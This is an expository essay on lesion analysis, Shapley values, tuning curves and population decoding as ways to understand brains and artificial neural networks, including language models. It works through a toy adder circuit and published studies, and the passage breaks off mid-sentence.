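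Let v be the share of the eight inputs for which CARRY is right when only the two copies of G can be disabled and the rest of the circuit is intact. With both copies at 0, v is 6/8. Restoring either copy raises v to 8/8, and restoring the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each copy adds 1/8, which is its Shapley value, and the two values add up to the 2/8 that the pair contributes. In general, the Shapley values of all the parts add up to the difference in v between the intact system and one with every part disabled. Interchangeable parts get equal values, and a part that never makes a difference gets 0.

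Single lesions can also overstate how much parts contribute. H and P each cause 2 errors in CARRY when held at 0, which suggests a combined contribution of 4/8. But P affects CARRY only through H, so holding both at 0 still causes only 2 errors. Their Shapley values are 1/8 each.

Both copies of G, as well as H and P, now have the same Shapley value, 1/8, even though the copies of G are substitutes for each other while H and P are links in a chain. We can distinguish the two pairs by taking what the parts of a pair contribute jointly and subtracting what each contributes when the other is disabled. For the copies of G this gives 2/8 − 2/8 − 2/8 = −2/8, and the negative sign indicates redundancy. For H and P it gives 2/8 − 0 − 0 = 2/8, which indicates that they only work together.

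Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every combination of working and disabled parts. A system with n parts has 2 to the power n combinations, which is 524,288 for 19 parts and a 1,057-digit number for the 6502's transistors. For all but small systems, researchers have to estimate the values from a random sample of orders.

### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, built on Jonas and Kording's lesion experiment. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays Space Invaders. A separate program compressed each frame into six numbers, and the network received the numbers for two frames and selected one of six actions. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,652 for a human. The network did use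 its input, since its score fell to 175 when it received noise instead of the game. Its score fell to 129 when the researchers shuffled its connection strengths.

They first lesioned each neuron and each connection on its own, running 512 trials of 16 games for each lesion. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions.

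Of the single connections, the one from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage when cut. Yet removing neuron 0 altogether, including that connection and ten others, did almost no harm. Neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons by Shapley value, and its connection to itself ranked first among the connections. A connection into neuron 0 from an input called −4 had seemed unimportant when cut alone, but it had a large negative Shapley value.

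The recorded activity explained why the second lesion restored the score. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". The input from −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. When only the self-connection is cut, neuron 0 wins the competition with the other actions and the player freezes. Cutting the input from −4 as well removes the excitation, and the score recovers. Neurologists call it a paradoxical lesion effect when a second lesion repairs the damage of the first. The classic example is the Sprague effect in cats, where damage to the superior colliculus can partly restore vision lost through an earlier lesion of the visual cortex. Disabling parts one at a time cannot reveal such an effect, even if every part is tested.

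Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how far each single lesion shifted the correlations between the neurons' activity. Larger shifts went with larger losses in score, but not with larger Shapley values. The agreement between shifts and losses is not independent support for the ranking from single lesions, because both measurements came from the same lesions and missed the same interactions.

The researchers knew the network's wiring completely, but nobody had designed it, so they had no independent measure of how much each neuron should contribute. The comparison used the Shapley values as its standard. The activity recordings support these values well for the two connections, but the recordings explain less well why neuron 0 ranks first, since the network plays about as well without it. Fakhar and Hilgetag also note that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes and does not show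 what the part computes.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), by Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, including Kording, applies the approach to a much larger network, Mixtral 8x7B. This language model has 256 "experts", sub-networks of which the model uses only some for each piece of text. Removing one expert in the first layer cut average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, while removing all seven others in that layer made little difference. The team then used contributions measured on simple arithmetic to choose which experts to remove during a test of school mathematics problems, on which the intact model scores about 65 per cent. Removing the 70 experts that had contributed least cut accuracy by only 14 per cent, while removing the 40 that had contributed most cut it to zero. The ranking therefore predicted the effect of lesions on a new task, but nobody knows Mixtral's mechanism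 well enough to check whether the ranking is right.

### Real strokes with an invented answer

Doctors can't choose where a stroke happens, and strokes follow blood vessels, so neighbouring areas are often damaged together. If every broken adder an engineer received had both G and H disabled, the engineer couldn't tell from them which gate did what.

Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, tested how badly this affects the standard methods. They took the real lesions of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and invented brain functions with known locations. A single area was responsible for the function in 41 models, and two areas shared it in another 50. Each model calculated the patients' test scores from their lesions. In the "binary" version, an area stopped working once its damage passed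 a threshold. In the "graded" version, performance fell in proportion to the damage.

They compared four methods. Two are univariate, meaning that they consider one area at a time. Lesion symptom correlation (LSC) correlates the damage in each area with the scores, and lesion symptom mapping (LSM) compares the scores of patients with and without damage to the area. The other two are multivariate and consider all areas jointly. Multi-area pattern prediction (MAPP) trains a program to predict the scores and measures how much worse it does without information about a given area. Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA) uses a similar program to predict scores for combinations of damage that no patient has, then estimates Shapley values.

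The next table gives the results for functions with a single responsible area. Accuracy is the share of areas that a method correctly classified as responsible or not. Misplaced contribution is the share of total credit that the method gave to the wrong areas.

| Method | Accuracy, binary | Misplaced contribution, binary | Accuracy, graded | Misplaced contribution, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSC | 33% | 92% | 29% | 91% |
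| LSM | 48% | 88% | 46% | 87% |
| LSM, corrected for lesion volume | 71% | 26% | 62% | 83% |
| MAPP | 100% | 0% | 96% | 2% |
| MSA | 100% | 0% | 95% | 7% |

(The article's text gives 80 per cent where its table gives 88.)

All four methods always found the right area, but the univariate ones also flagged many wrong ones. In the binary models, LSM flagged about 21 wrong areas for each right one, a precision of about 4.5 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for picking areas at random. Most of the false alarms were in areas that strokes tend to damage together with the right one. Accuracy again makes the methods look better than they are, since flagging no areas at all would score 97.6 per cent. MSA, with an accuracy of 95 per cent, still flagged about two wrong areas along with the right one, although it gave them little weight.

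Functions with two responsible areas were harder. When performance failed only if both areas were damaged, as with the duplicated gate, MAPP was 98 per cent accurate and MSA 93 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for LSC and 47 per cent for LSM. When performance was the average of how intact the two areas were, MAPP's accuracy fell to 52 per cent and MSA's to 64 per cent. For one such pair, which researchers have linked to the neglect of one side of space after a stroke, MAPP scored 26 per cent, slightly below LSM's 29 per cent. However, MAPP gave only 10 per cent of its total credit to the wrong areas, compared with 89 per cent for LSM.

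The comparison also favoured the multivariate methods because Zavaglia and colleagues trained the programs behind MAPP and MSA in two or three ways and reported the most accurate version. A doctor couldn't choose this way without knowing the right answer. This could explain some of the perfect scores, but hardly the gap between 48 and 100 per cent. The wider literature is less settled, and Zavaglia and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of five univariate and eight multivariate methods that found no clear winner.

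A perfect score in this test means only that a method found the right place, because the invented functions had a location and a rule for combining damage but no computation to discover.

### When the rest of the system responds

Damaging a transistor does not change its neighbours, but neurons adjust to the loss of an input, so the effect of a brain lesion depends on how long afterwards the experimenter measures it.

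In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) compared sudden silencing with permanent damage in two species. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting a drug that silences the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill in all five rats tested. But rats whose motor cortex the laboratory had destroyed performed normally when they returned to the task five to ten days later. One rat that underwent both procedures failed under the lowest dose of the drug but did well ten days after the lesion.

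In zebra finches, a region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the region believed to generate the timing of the song. Five birds whose Nif was destroyed on both sides began to sing again two days later, and their songs were close to the originals. When Nif was silenced with a drug instead, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the formless practice of young birds.

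To see what happened in between, the team destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds where the lesion succeeded, activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours, and the song was reliably back to normal by the second day. Most likely, HVC can produce the song without instructions from Nif, but falters when it suddenly loses Nif's excitation, until its neurons readjust how easily they fire. A simulated chain of neurons that could make this adjustment recovered in the same way. Someone with only the drug results would have mistakenly credited Nif with HVC's role in producing the song.

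Recovered behaviour does not prove that the mechanism has been restored. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large share of the inhibitory neurons in songbirds' HVC. The song broke down for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost unchanged, although some HVC activity stayed abnormal.

Disabling part of a trained language model (ablation) often does less damage than expected, because other parts immediately make up for some of the loss. This happens without rewiring, since the model's connections don't change as it runs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, another layer's effect increased. The paper named this the Hydra effect, and other researchers call it self-repair.

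Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out how to separate the damage from the repair. Their models read sentences in which two people go somewhere and one of them gives something to the other, and must supply the other's name. A few attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, promote the right name. Other heads hold it back. The team disabled some of the promoting heads and split the result exactly:

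loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup from other parts − change in final scaling

The heads that suppress the name respond to the heads that promote it, so they suppress it less when the promoting heads are disabled. In GPT-2 XL, disabling the ten strongest promoting heads triggered 0.97 units of repair, measured in the scores the model gives to possible next words. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and backup for 0.51.

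How much a model compensates for a lesion depends on its size. When the researchers removed a contribution of 0.5 units from each of six models in the Pythia family, the smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up the whole loss and ended slightly above its normal score. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38 units, so the same lesion would look harmless in the smallest model and serious in the largest.

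*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) disabled the five attention heads most involved in continuing a repeated sequence. This destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 per cent of the ability, depending on the model, and the loss was smallest in two of the larger ones. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but five heads are a smaller part of a larger model, and the experiment, unlike that of Gupta and colleagues, did not equalise how much the lesion removed. Many other heads also did the same work. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, disabling the whole group of 443 connected heads destroyed 97.1 per cent of the ability.

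Redundancy between parts can change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked two attention heads that help a small Pythia model interpret ambiguous words. Early in training, disabling both heads did much more damage than disabling either one alone. By the end, disabling one of them did nearly as much damage as disabling both. A single lesion would therefore have understated that head's importance early in training but not at the end.

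It is tempting to describe self-repair as an emergency response, in which idle parts step in when they detect a loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts were active all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried about half of the answer. Instead of simply deleting these neurons' signal, they turned it down in steps, from its normal value of +1 through 0 to −1, where the neurons signalled the opposite answer. They then measured the effect of other components further on in the model:

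effect of a component = its own baseline + slope × strength of the signal

If a part switches on only in an emergency, its effect should stay the same until the signal falls below some level, and then jump. If a part always opposes the signal, its effect should change in a straight line with the signal's strength, and removing the signal only removes the opposition. The team tested 81 components. For 68 of them, the slope was reliably different from zero, and lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the effects at two others well. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the team chose components whose outputs were related to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal may differ elsewhere. If the account holds more widely, much of what looks like repair is the loss of opposition from parts that are working as usual.

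### From whether a part matters to what it does

A lesion that changes behaviour shows that the part matters for that task, given that kind of damage and the state of the rest of the system at that moment. A lesion without effect shows less, since the part may have a backup or the task may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the songbirds with self-repair in language models and distinguish causal relevance from causal role. In both cases, the observed change combines the loss of the part with the response of the rest of the system, so several accounts of what the part does may fit the same result. They recommend stating in advance what operation a part performs and deriving predictions that would fail if it did something else. Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise suggest using single lesions more to test hypotheses than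 to map functions onto places.

Lesions of the adder reveal more when the experimenter has a hypothesis to test. Suppose the experimenter suspects that CARRY is an OR gate with two inputs, G and H. Holding H at 0 should then make CARRY a copy of G. Under this lesion CARRY is on only for 110 and 111, so G must be detecting that A and B are both 1. Holding G at 0 likewise makes CARRY a copy of H. CARRY then comes on for 011 and 101, and would also come on for 111 if the circuit were the variant with the extra OR gate, so this lesion also shows which of the two designs is in use. The same lesions made G and H look identical when the experimenter only counted errors. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the microprocessor contained them.

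## Tuning curves: what a single component responds to

An experimenter who has no hypothesis yet about what a component does usually starts by recording its activity while something else changes. A tuning curve plots the component's average activity against the value of some external variable. To make one for a neuron in the visual cortex, the experimenter shows an animal a bar of light at one angle several times, counts the neuron's spikes each time and averages the counts, then repeats this for other angles.

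Much of what neuroscientists believe about single neurons comes from tuning curves. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the cat's visual cortex that fire most when a bar has a particular orientation, and less as the bar turns away from it. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found "place cells" in the rat's hippocampus, which fire when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. These results are easy to repeat and picture, and collecting them takes only one electrode. But a tuning curve is only a correlation between activity and a variable that the experimenter chose, so it does not by itself show that the first kind of cell detects edges or that the rat uses the second to tell where it is.

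### Transistors tuned to brightness

Jonas and Kording made tuning curves for the transistors of the 6502, using the brightness of the picture as the external variable. They calculated each pixel's brightness from its red, green and blue values. They then counted how often each transistor had switched from off to on during the previous 100 time steps, and averaged these counts for each level of brightness, correcting for how often that level occurred. They used Space Invaders because its pixels were spread most evenly over the brightness levels. They measured how well each curve fitted a bell-shaped Gaussian, and sorted the curves by eye into "simple" and "complex". Vision researchers use the same terms for two kinds of cell in the visual cortex.

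A small number of transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of them, none of which is directly involved in setting the brightness of a pixel. The TIA, not the processor, draws the picture, so the path from any one transistor to the screen is long and highly nonlinear. A physiologist with the same five curves and no circuit diagram might well have concluded that these transistors were brightness cells.

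Five examples show that a clean tuning curve can mislead. Jonas and Kording picked them as illustrations, so they can't be used to calculate how often clean curves mislead. Some of the tuning may also be due to chance, because each game uses only a few colours and each curve therefore has only a few points. A bell curve with adjustable height, centre and width will pass close to many sets of so few points, so some of the 3,510 transistors should fit one well by luck.

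Plotting the processor's activity against the clock or the current instruction would probably have given more sensible curves than plotting it against brightness. But only someone who already knows about clocks and instructions would think of trying them, and a neuroscientist choosing a variable for an unfamiliar brain area doesn't have the equivalent knowledge.

### Tuning in the adder

In the adder, we can compare each curve with what the gate actually does. Suppose a physiologist suspects that the circuit is related to quantity and plots each gate's average activity against the total A + B + C, with all eight combinations of inputs equally common.

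| Gate | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| SUM | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CARRY | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

P compares A with B and never receives C, so it can't be a detector of middling totals, although its symmetrical curve makes it look like one. Its activity varies with the total because A and B are two of the three numbers in it. H looks like a detector of exactly 2, but it stays off for the input 110, whose total is 2. The curves for SUM and CARRY completely describe what those gates signal: SUM is on when the total is odd, and CARRY is on when it is at least 2. But they don't show how the circuit computes those outputs.

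Plotting P against simpler variables is even less informative. P is on for half the inputs whether A is 0 or 1, so its tuning curve for A is flat, as are its curves for B and C. The curves therefore don't distinguish A and B, which together completely determine P, from C, which never reaches it. Only a plot against A + B, without C, shows the real pattern of 0, 1, 0. The method works well here if the physiologist guesses the right variable, but the curves give little help in choosing it.

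### How false tuning arises

Correlations among the inputs can make a component look tuned to something it never receives. Suppose the adder receives only the inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110. P is then on exactly when C is on, and a physiologist would report perfect tuning to C, even though no electrical path carries C to P. The match arises because A and B together determine C in these four inputs. Natural scenes contain many such correlations, which is one reason experimenters prefer artificial stimuli whose features they can vary independently.

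Another cause is a component's position in the chain of events. As Jonas and Kording point out, a neuron can be tuned to a quantity whether it calculates that quantity, supplies something to the calculation, or only receives the result. G and H are both tuned to the total because they feed CARRY. In a row of adders, the H gate of the next column to the left is also tuned to this column's total, because it can come on only when a carry arrives. With random digits in that column, its curve is 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2. The curve does not show that this gate plays no part in producing the carry it receives.

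Jonas and Kording think that a third cause, changes in the stage of the game, probably explains their five transistors. In an invented example, a game spends half its time preparing a screen that is 90 per cent dark and half its time showing one that is 90 per cent bright. A transistor in a housekeeping routine switches 20 times per 100 steps during the preparation and 5 times afterwards, whatever the pixel's brightness. It therefore averages 18.5 switches per 100 steps before a dark pixel and 6.5 before a bright one, which looks like a strong preference for darkness. The curve is flat within each stage, so calculating it separately for each stage would reveal the mistake, provided the experimenter knows that the stages exist. Animals also go through stages in a task, as they wait, decide, move and collect a reward.

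Jonas and Kording allow that tuning curves may be better justified in the brain, which seems more modular than the chip. They add that this modularity may be an illusion, since researchers who look closely within one brain area often find a wide variety of responses.

### Whether selective units matter

In an artificial network, researchers can record a unit's tuning and then disable it, which tests directly whether sharply tuned units are the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this with networks that sort images into classes. They borrowed an index from neuroscience to measure how selective a unit is:

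selectivity = (m − r) ÷ (m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and r is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0.

A 2018 study set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) concluded from this finding that the critical units were as likely to have ambiguous tuning as clear tuning.

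*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) repeated the lesions but measured the damage to each class separately. Removing a unit selective for beds hardly changed overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it greatly harmed recognition of classes related to beds. With hundreds of classes, a large loss in a few of them barely changes the average. The unit's tuning was therefore informative about its effect, but overall accuracy was too coarse a measure to show this.

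Redundancy between units also complicates these lesions. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by intervening during training, adding a penalty for selectivity to the training loss so that the network had to find a solution without sharply selective units. According to the follow-up essay *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. This is stronger evidence than single lesions provide, but a network that did learn selective units may still be using them.

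These early experiments also measured selectivity only for whole classes. A unit that detects fur would respond to cats, dogs and bears, so it would get a low score even though its function is obvious. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine selectivity for features.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, ask what we can infer from the label "selective". They showed 35 trained networks the pictures that researchers use to locate face, body and scene areas in human brains, and kept units that responded much more to one category than to each of the others. Every trained network had such units. Because a unit can pass this test either by responding only to faces or by responding to everything but somewhat more to faces, Dipani and Ratan Murty compared responses picture by picture, using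 515 photographs that eight people had viewed in a brain scanner.

The face areas of different people agreed almost perfectly, with a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.98, and the body and scene areas agreed equally well. Even the best network's units fell 0.25 to 0.32 short of this human level. The face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and the body units depended heavily on whether limbs were visible. Selecting units with a different set of test pictures gave largely different units. Two components can therefore prefer the same category but have quite different tuning.

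Dipani and Ratan Murty then removed the selective units, and the remaining ones predicted activity in the corresponding brain areas about as well as before. The selective units alone did substantially worse. They measured how well the network predicts brain scans, not how well it recognises faces, so the lesions don't show that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task. Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence for that claim, alongside Morcos and colleagues.

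Prince, Alvarez and Konkle did test recognition in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. Their networks learned from natural images without labels and developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Disabling the units for one category caused a recognition deficit specific to that category, which fits the result for beds. Tuning to a category seems to predict fairly well which category the network will recognize less well without the selective units, but to predict poorly how much one unit matters to the network as a whole. Tuning also leaves open what the units compute, since a perfect double dissociation can occur even when two functions share a part, as with the adder's SUM and H gates.

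### Activity and causal contribution

Even a complete record of a component's activity may be a poor guide to what the component contributes. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, extended the Shapley value to vary over time. They disabled many combinations of components and recorded how the output changed at each time step. From this they calculated each component's contribution at every step, and the contributions at each step add up to the output.

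The first test used one artificial neuron that receives 30 sine waves. If the neuron simply adds the waves, each wave's contribution is the wave itself. If it also doubles the total, each contribution is twice the wave. Many artificial neurons instead squeeze the total into the range from −1 to 1. A wave's contribution then depends on the other 29, because the same input has little effect when the output is already near −1 or 1. This distorts each wave's contribution in a way that can't be determined from a recording of that wave alone.

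Fakhar and colleagues then trained a network of 36 neurons to continue a chaotic series of numbers. Neuron 32 made a large contribution even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, which is almost flat compared with its contribution. Other neurons had very similar activity to one another but very different contributions. The contribution rose and fell with the activity in some neurons, moved in the opposite direction in others, and was unrelated to it in still others.

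The output layer partly explains this, because it multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight before summing the results. The neuron with the largest weight contributed a lot although its activity varied little, and the reverse was true of the neuron with the smallest weight. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the analysis 50 times from different random starting points. Someone who recorded all 36 neurons but did not know the weights would have overlooked the ones whose activity varied little.

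This network is small, and a neuron's contribution includes the effect of removing it on the other neurons, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron itself carries much of the answer. There is a similar mismatch in the adder, where P is on for half of all inputs and G for only a quarter, but a single G has a Shapley value of 2/8 for CARRY and P only 1/8.

### The case for single neurons

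Other evidence supports looking at single units. Hu and colleagues warn against assuming either that the neuron is the right unit of explanation or that it is the wrong one. They cite Bau and colleagues (2020), who found units in image networks that matched recognisable concepts and showed that manipulating those units changed the network's behaviour. An interpretation that holds up under such manipulation has passed a test that was never applied to the brightness transistors.

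Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give a theoretical reason to expect meaningful tuning in brains. A network can usually spread the same information over its neurons in many ways. For example, two neurons could each carry a different variable, or each carry a mixture of the two, and later neurons could recover both variables either way. If nothing favoured one arrangement, the tuning curves of single neurons would be arbitrary. They argue that biology does favour one, because firing rates can't fall below zero and spikes use energy.

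For example, suppose two independent variables, x and y, each range evenly from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries only x needs a baseline rate of 1 to avoid going below zero. A neuron that carries the mixture (x + y) ÷ √2, which has the same variance, can dip to −1.41 and so needs a baseline of 1.41. Mixing therefore requires 41 per cent more activity, so a brain that minimizes activity should give each variable its own neuron. But if x and y never reached their extremes together, the mixture would not dip as low and might require no more activity than separate neurons.

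Whittington and Dorrell also describe a case, devised by Jarvis and colleagues, in which neurons' tuning reveals which algorithm a network has learned. The network must solve XOR on four points, but each point has an extra coordinate that separates the two classes by a small or large margin. When the margin is large, the network uses the extra coordinate, and its hidden layer represents the four points with two neurons. When the margin is small, it computes XOR instead and uses four neurons, one for each point.

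The adder and its variant, which have identical outputs, are a similar case. In the variant, H is also on when the total is 3, so its curve is 0, 0, 2/3, 1 instead of 0, 0, 2/3, 0. A physiologist who knew that the circuit was one of these two designs could tell which it was from H's tuning curve, without any lesions. Tuning curves are a good way to choose between candidate algorithms that someone has already proposed.

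The theory is less useful to someone without candidates. It explains why a neuron should carry one variable rather than a mixture, but each of the adder's gates already has a single job, and P still looked like a detector of middling totals. Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". Their best examples come from navigation and planning, and they concede that in vision, researchers often know neither the algorithm nor the task.

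### Are the neurons of large models legible?

Many researchers who study artificial networks had given up on interpreting single neurons because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons wherever they won't interfere. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts.

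In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the evidence and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped build the original case for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the cat and car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. If so, its tuning seemed incoherent because researchers had plotted it against kinds of object. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

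The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The tools made some neurons appear to have extra jobs. One neuron that responded to the Titanic also fired in places that seemed unrelated to the ship. The next word in those places was often "boat", which the tool missed because it covered only the preceding text.

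In this account, many of the other odd combinations grew out of what the neuron first detected. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what is regarded as a single thing. Almost any set of responses can seem related if the idea of relatedness is flexible enough, so the estimates need a test that an invented connection would fail.

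A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only the description, could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. The second model could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

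In the most demanding test, the researchers disabled a neuron and then restored the activity that its description predicted for each word. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that they judged repairable. The result covers only strong activations, but those seem to be the ones that matter, since removing the weakest 92.2 per cent raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Unlike the brightness curves, these descriptions partly predict how a neuron affects the rest of the system.

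Nobody has an independent account of Qwen's mechanism to check the neuron descriptions against, and even a correct description of every neuron would leave out how the neurons work together. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings is understood. Both were responding to the essay, which appeared before the companion paper's tests.

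*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a problem that also applies to those tests. One of the main reasons to study a model's insides is that it may do something new in a situation unlike its training, so it matters a great deal which texts researchers use to check a description. In the adder, for example, the description "on when C is on" predicts P perfectly on the inputs 000, 011, 101 and 110 but is wrong on all four of the others.

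## Population decoding and dimensionality reduction

Some information in a system can be detected only by examining several components together. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still predict the details of an animal's task from the joint activity of many neurons, even after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for those details. Neuroscientists who can record hundreds or thousands of cells at once therefore often analyse the whole population.

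Population decoding starts from a variable that the researcher already has in mind, such as the position of a rat. The researcher records many components along with the true value of the variable, and fits a formula that predicts the variable from the activity:

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is the activity of one component. The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit some of the recordings, then tests the predictions on the rest. A decoder that uses only a weighted sum like this is linear. People who study artificial neural networks call this procedure probing and the decoder a probe.

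Dimensionality reduction needs no variable in advance. It summarises the activity of many components by a few signals that change over time, and the researcher then tries to work out what the signals mean. Jonas and Kording used a version called non-negative matrix factorisation. The recording is a table X, with a row for each component and a column for each time step. The method looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that

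minimise ||X − WH||², with no negative numbers in W or H

The expression is the total squared difference between the recording and its reconstruction. Each row of H (a table here, not the adder's gate) is one summary signal, and W gives how strongly each component follows each signal. Because no entry in W or H is negative, the signals can add to one another but not cancel.

In the adder, for example, gates G and H are never on together, so CARRY's activity is exactly G's plus H's, and two signals reproduce all three gates without error. In the variant, G and H are both on when all three inputs are 1. Their sum is then 2 but CARRY is still 1, so an exact summary needs three signals. CARRY is the same OR gate in both circuits, but a weighted sum of G and H describes it exactly only when the two are never on together.

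### What the factorisation found on the chip

Jonas and Kording applied the method to the states of all 3,510 transistors over the first 100,000 time steps of each game. Using six summary signals reduced the data from 351 million numbers per game to about 621,000. They present the results for Space Invaders, where the six signals had clear, repetitive time courses.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" correlated six summary signals of a chip's activity with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose was known. One summary signal matched the chip's clock, another matched the opposite phase of the clock, and a third matched the read-write signal, which shows whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it. The study trained no decoder, so the results don't show how accurately anyone could predict these signals from the activity. The researchers also chose the number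 of summary signals by hand and displayed only the clearest of the 150 correlations.

The clock result is correct, since the 6502 runs on a two-phase clock. But the clock switches the same way whether the processor is adding two numbers, storing one or jumping to another part of the program. Knowing the clock exists explains why the chip works in steps, but not what happens in any of them. The read-write signal is a little more informative, because a write means the processor is sending a byte out. But it doesn't show which instruction caused the write, where the byte came from or how the chip calculated it. None of the three matches leads to the decoder, the registers or the adders.

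The method's objective helps explain why it found these signals. If 400 transistors follow the clock, 8 follow a carry between two adders, and all of them switch equally often, leaving out the clock adds 50 times as much error as leaving out the carry. With only six signals available, the method will capture activity that many transistors share, even if the computation depends on something that only a few do.

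Jonas and Kording say that the recordings cover a narrow range of behaviour, and that the method captures only linear relationships and cannot represent the chip's hierarchy of gates, adders and larger units. They suggest methods that search for hierarchical structure, and think useful results should carry over from one chip to another and guide new experiments.

### Strong signals and important signals

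Training a network on a chosen task lets researchers measure how far the strength of a signal can differ from its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave a small network 32 binary inputs and trained it to report an easy variable, the value of one input, and a hard variable, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network reported both perfectly on new data.

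The researchers examined the layer just before the output, where the two variables have the same role, each determining one yes-or-no answer. The easy variable nevertheless accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in that layer's activity and the hard one for only about 5 per cent, according to a later discussion in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers plotted the activity along the two directions in which it varied most, the points fell into two clusters, one for each value of the easy variable, and the hard variable had no visible effect. Someone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network was doing something very simple.

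Part of the difference arose because the network normally learns the easy variable first, and training it on the hard one first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that a hard variable can be computed in several ways. For example, A XOR B is "A OR B, but not A AND B", and it is also "A without B, or B without A". Different units may carry different intermediate results, which spreads the computation over more dimensions. Training the hard variable first and also counting every pattern of its inputs eliminated the gap. But that analysis requires knowing which inputs matter, and a neuroscientist usually doesn't.

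Ignoring signal strength and treating every dimension equally would not solve the problem, because the analysis would then mostly describe noise. The network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of the layer's activity have no effect on its behaviour.

### Information that is present but not used

Decoding is less affected by this bias, because a decoder can give a weak signal a large weight. It has a different weakness, which is that it can recover variables the system never uses. In the adder, P and G are enough to read A OR B:

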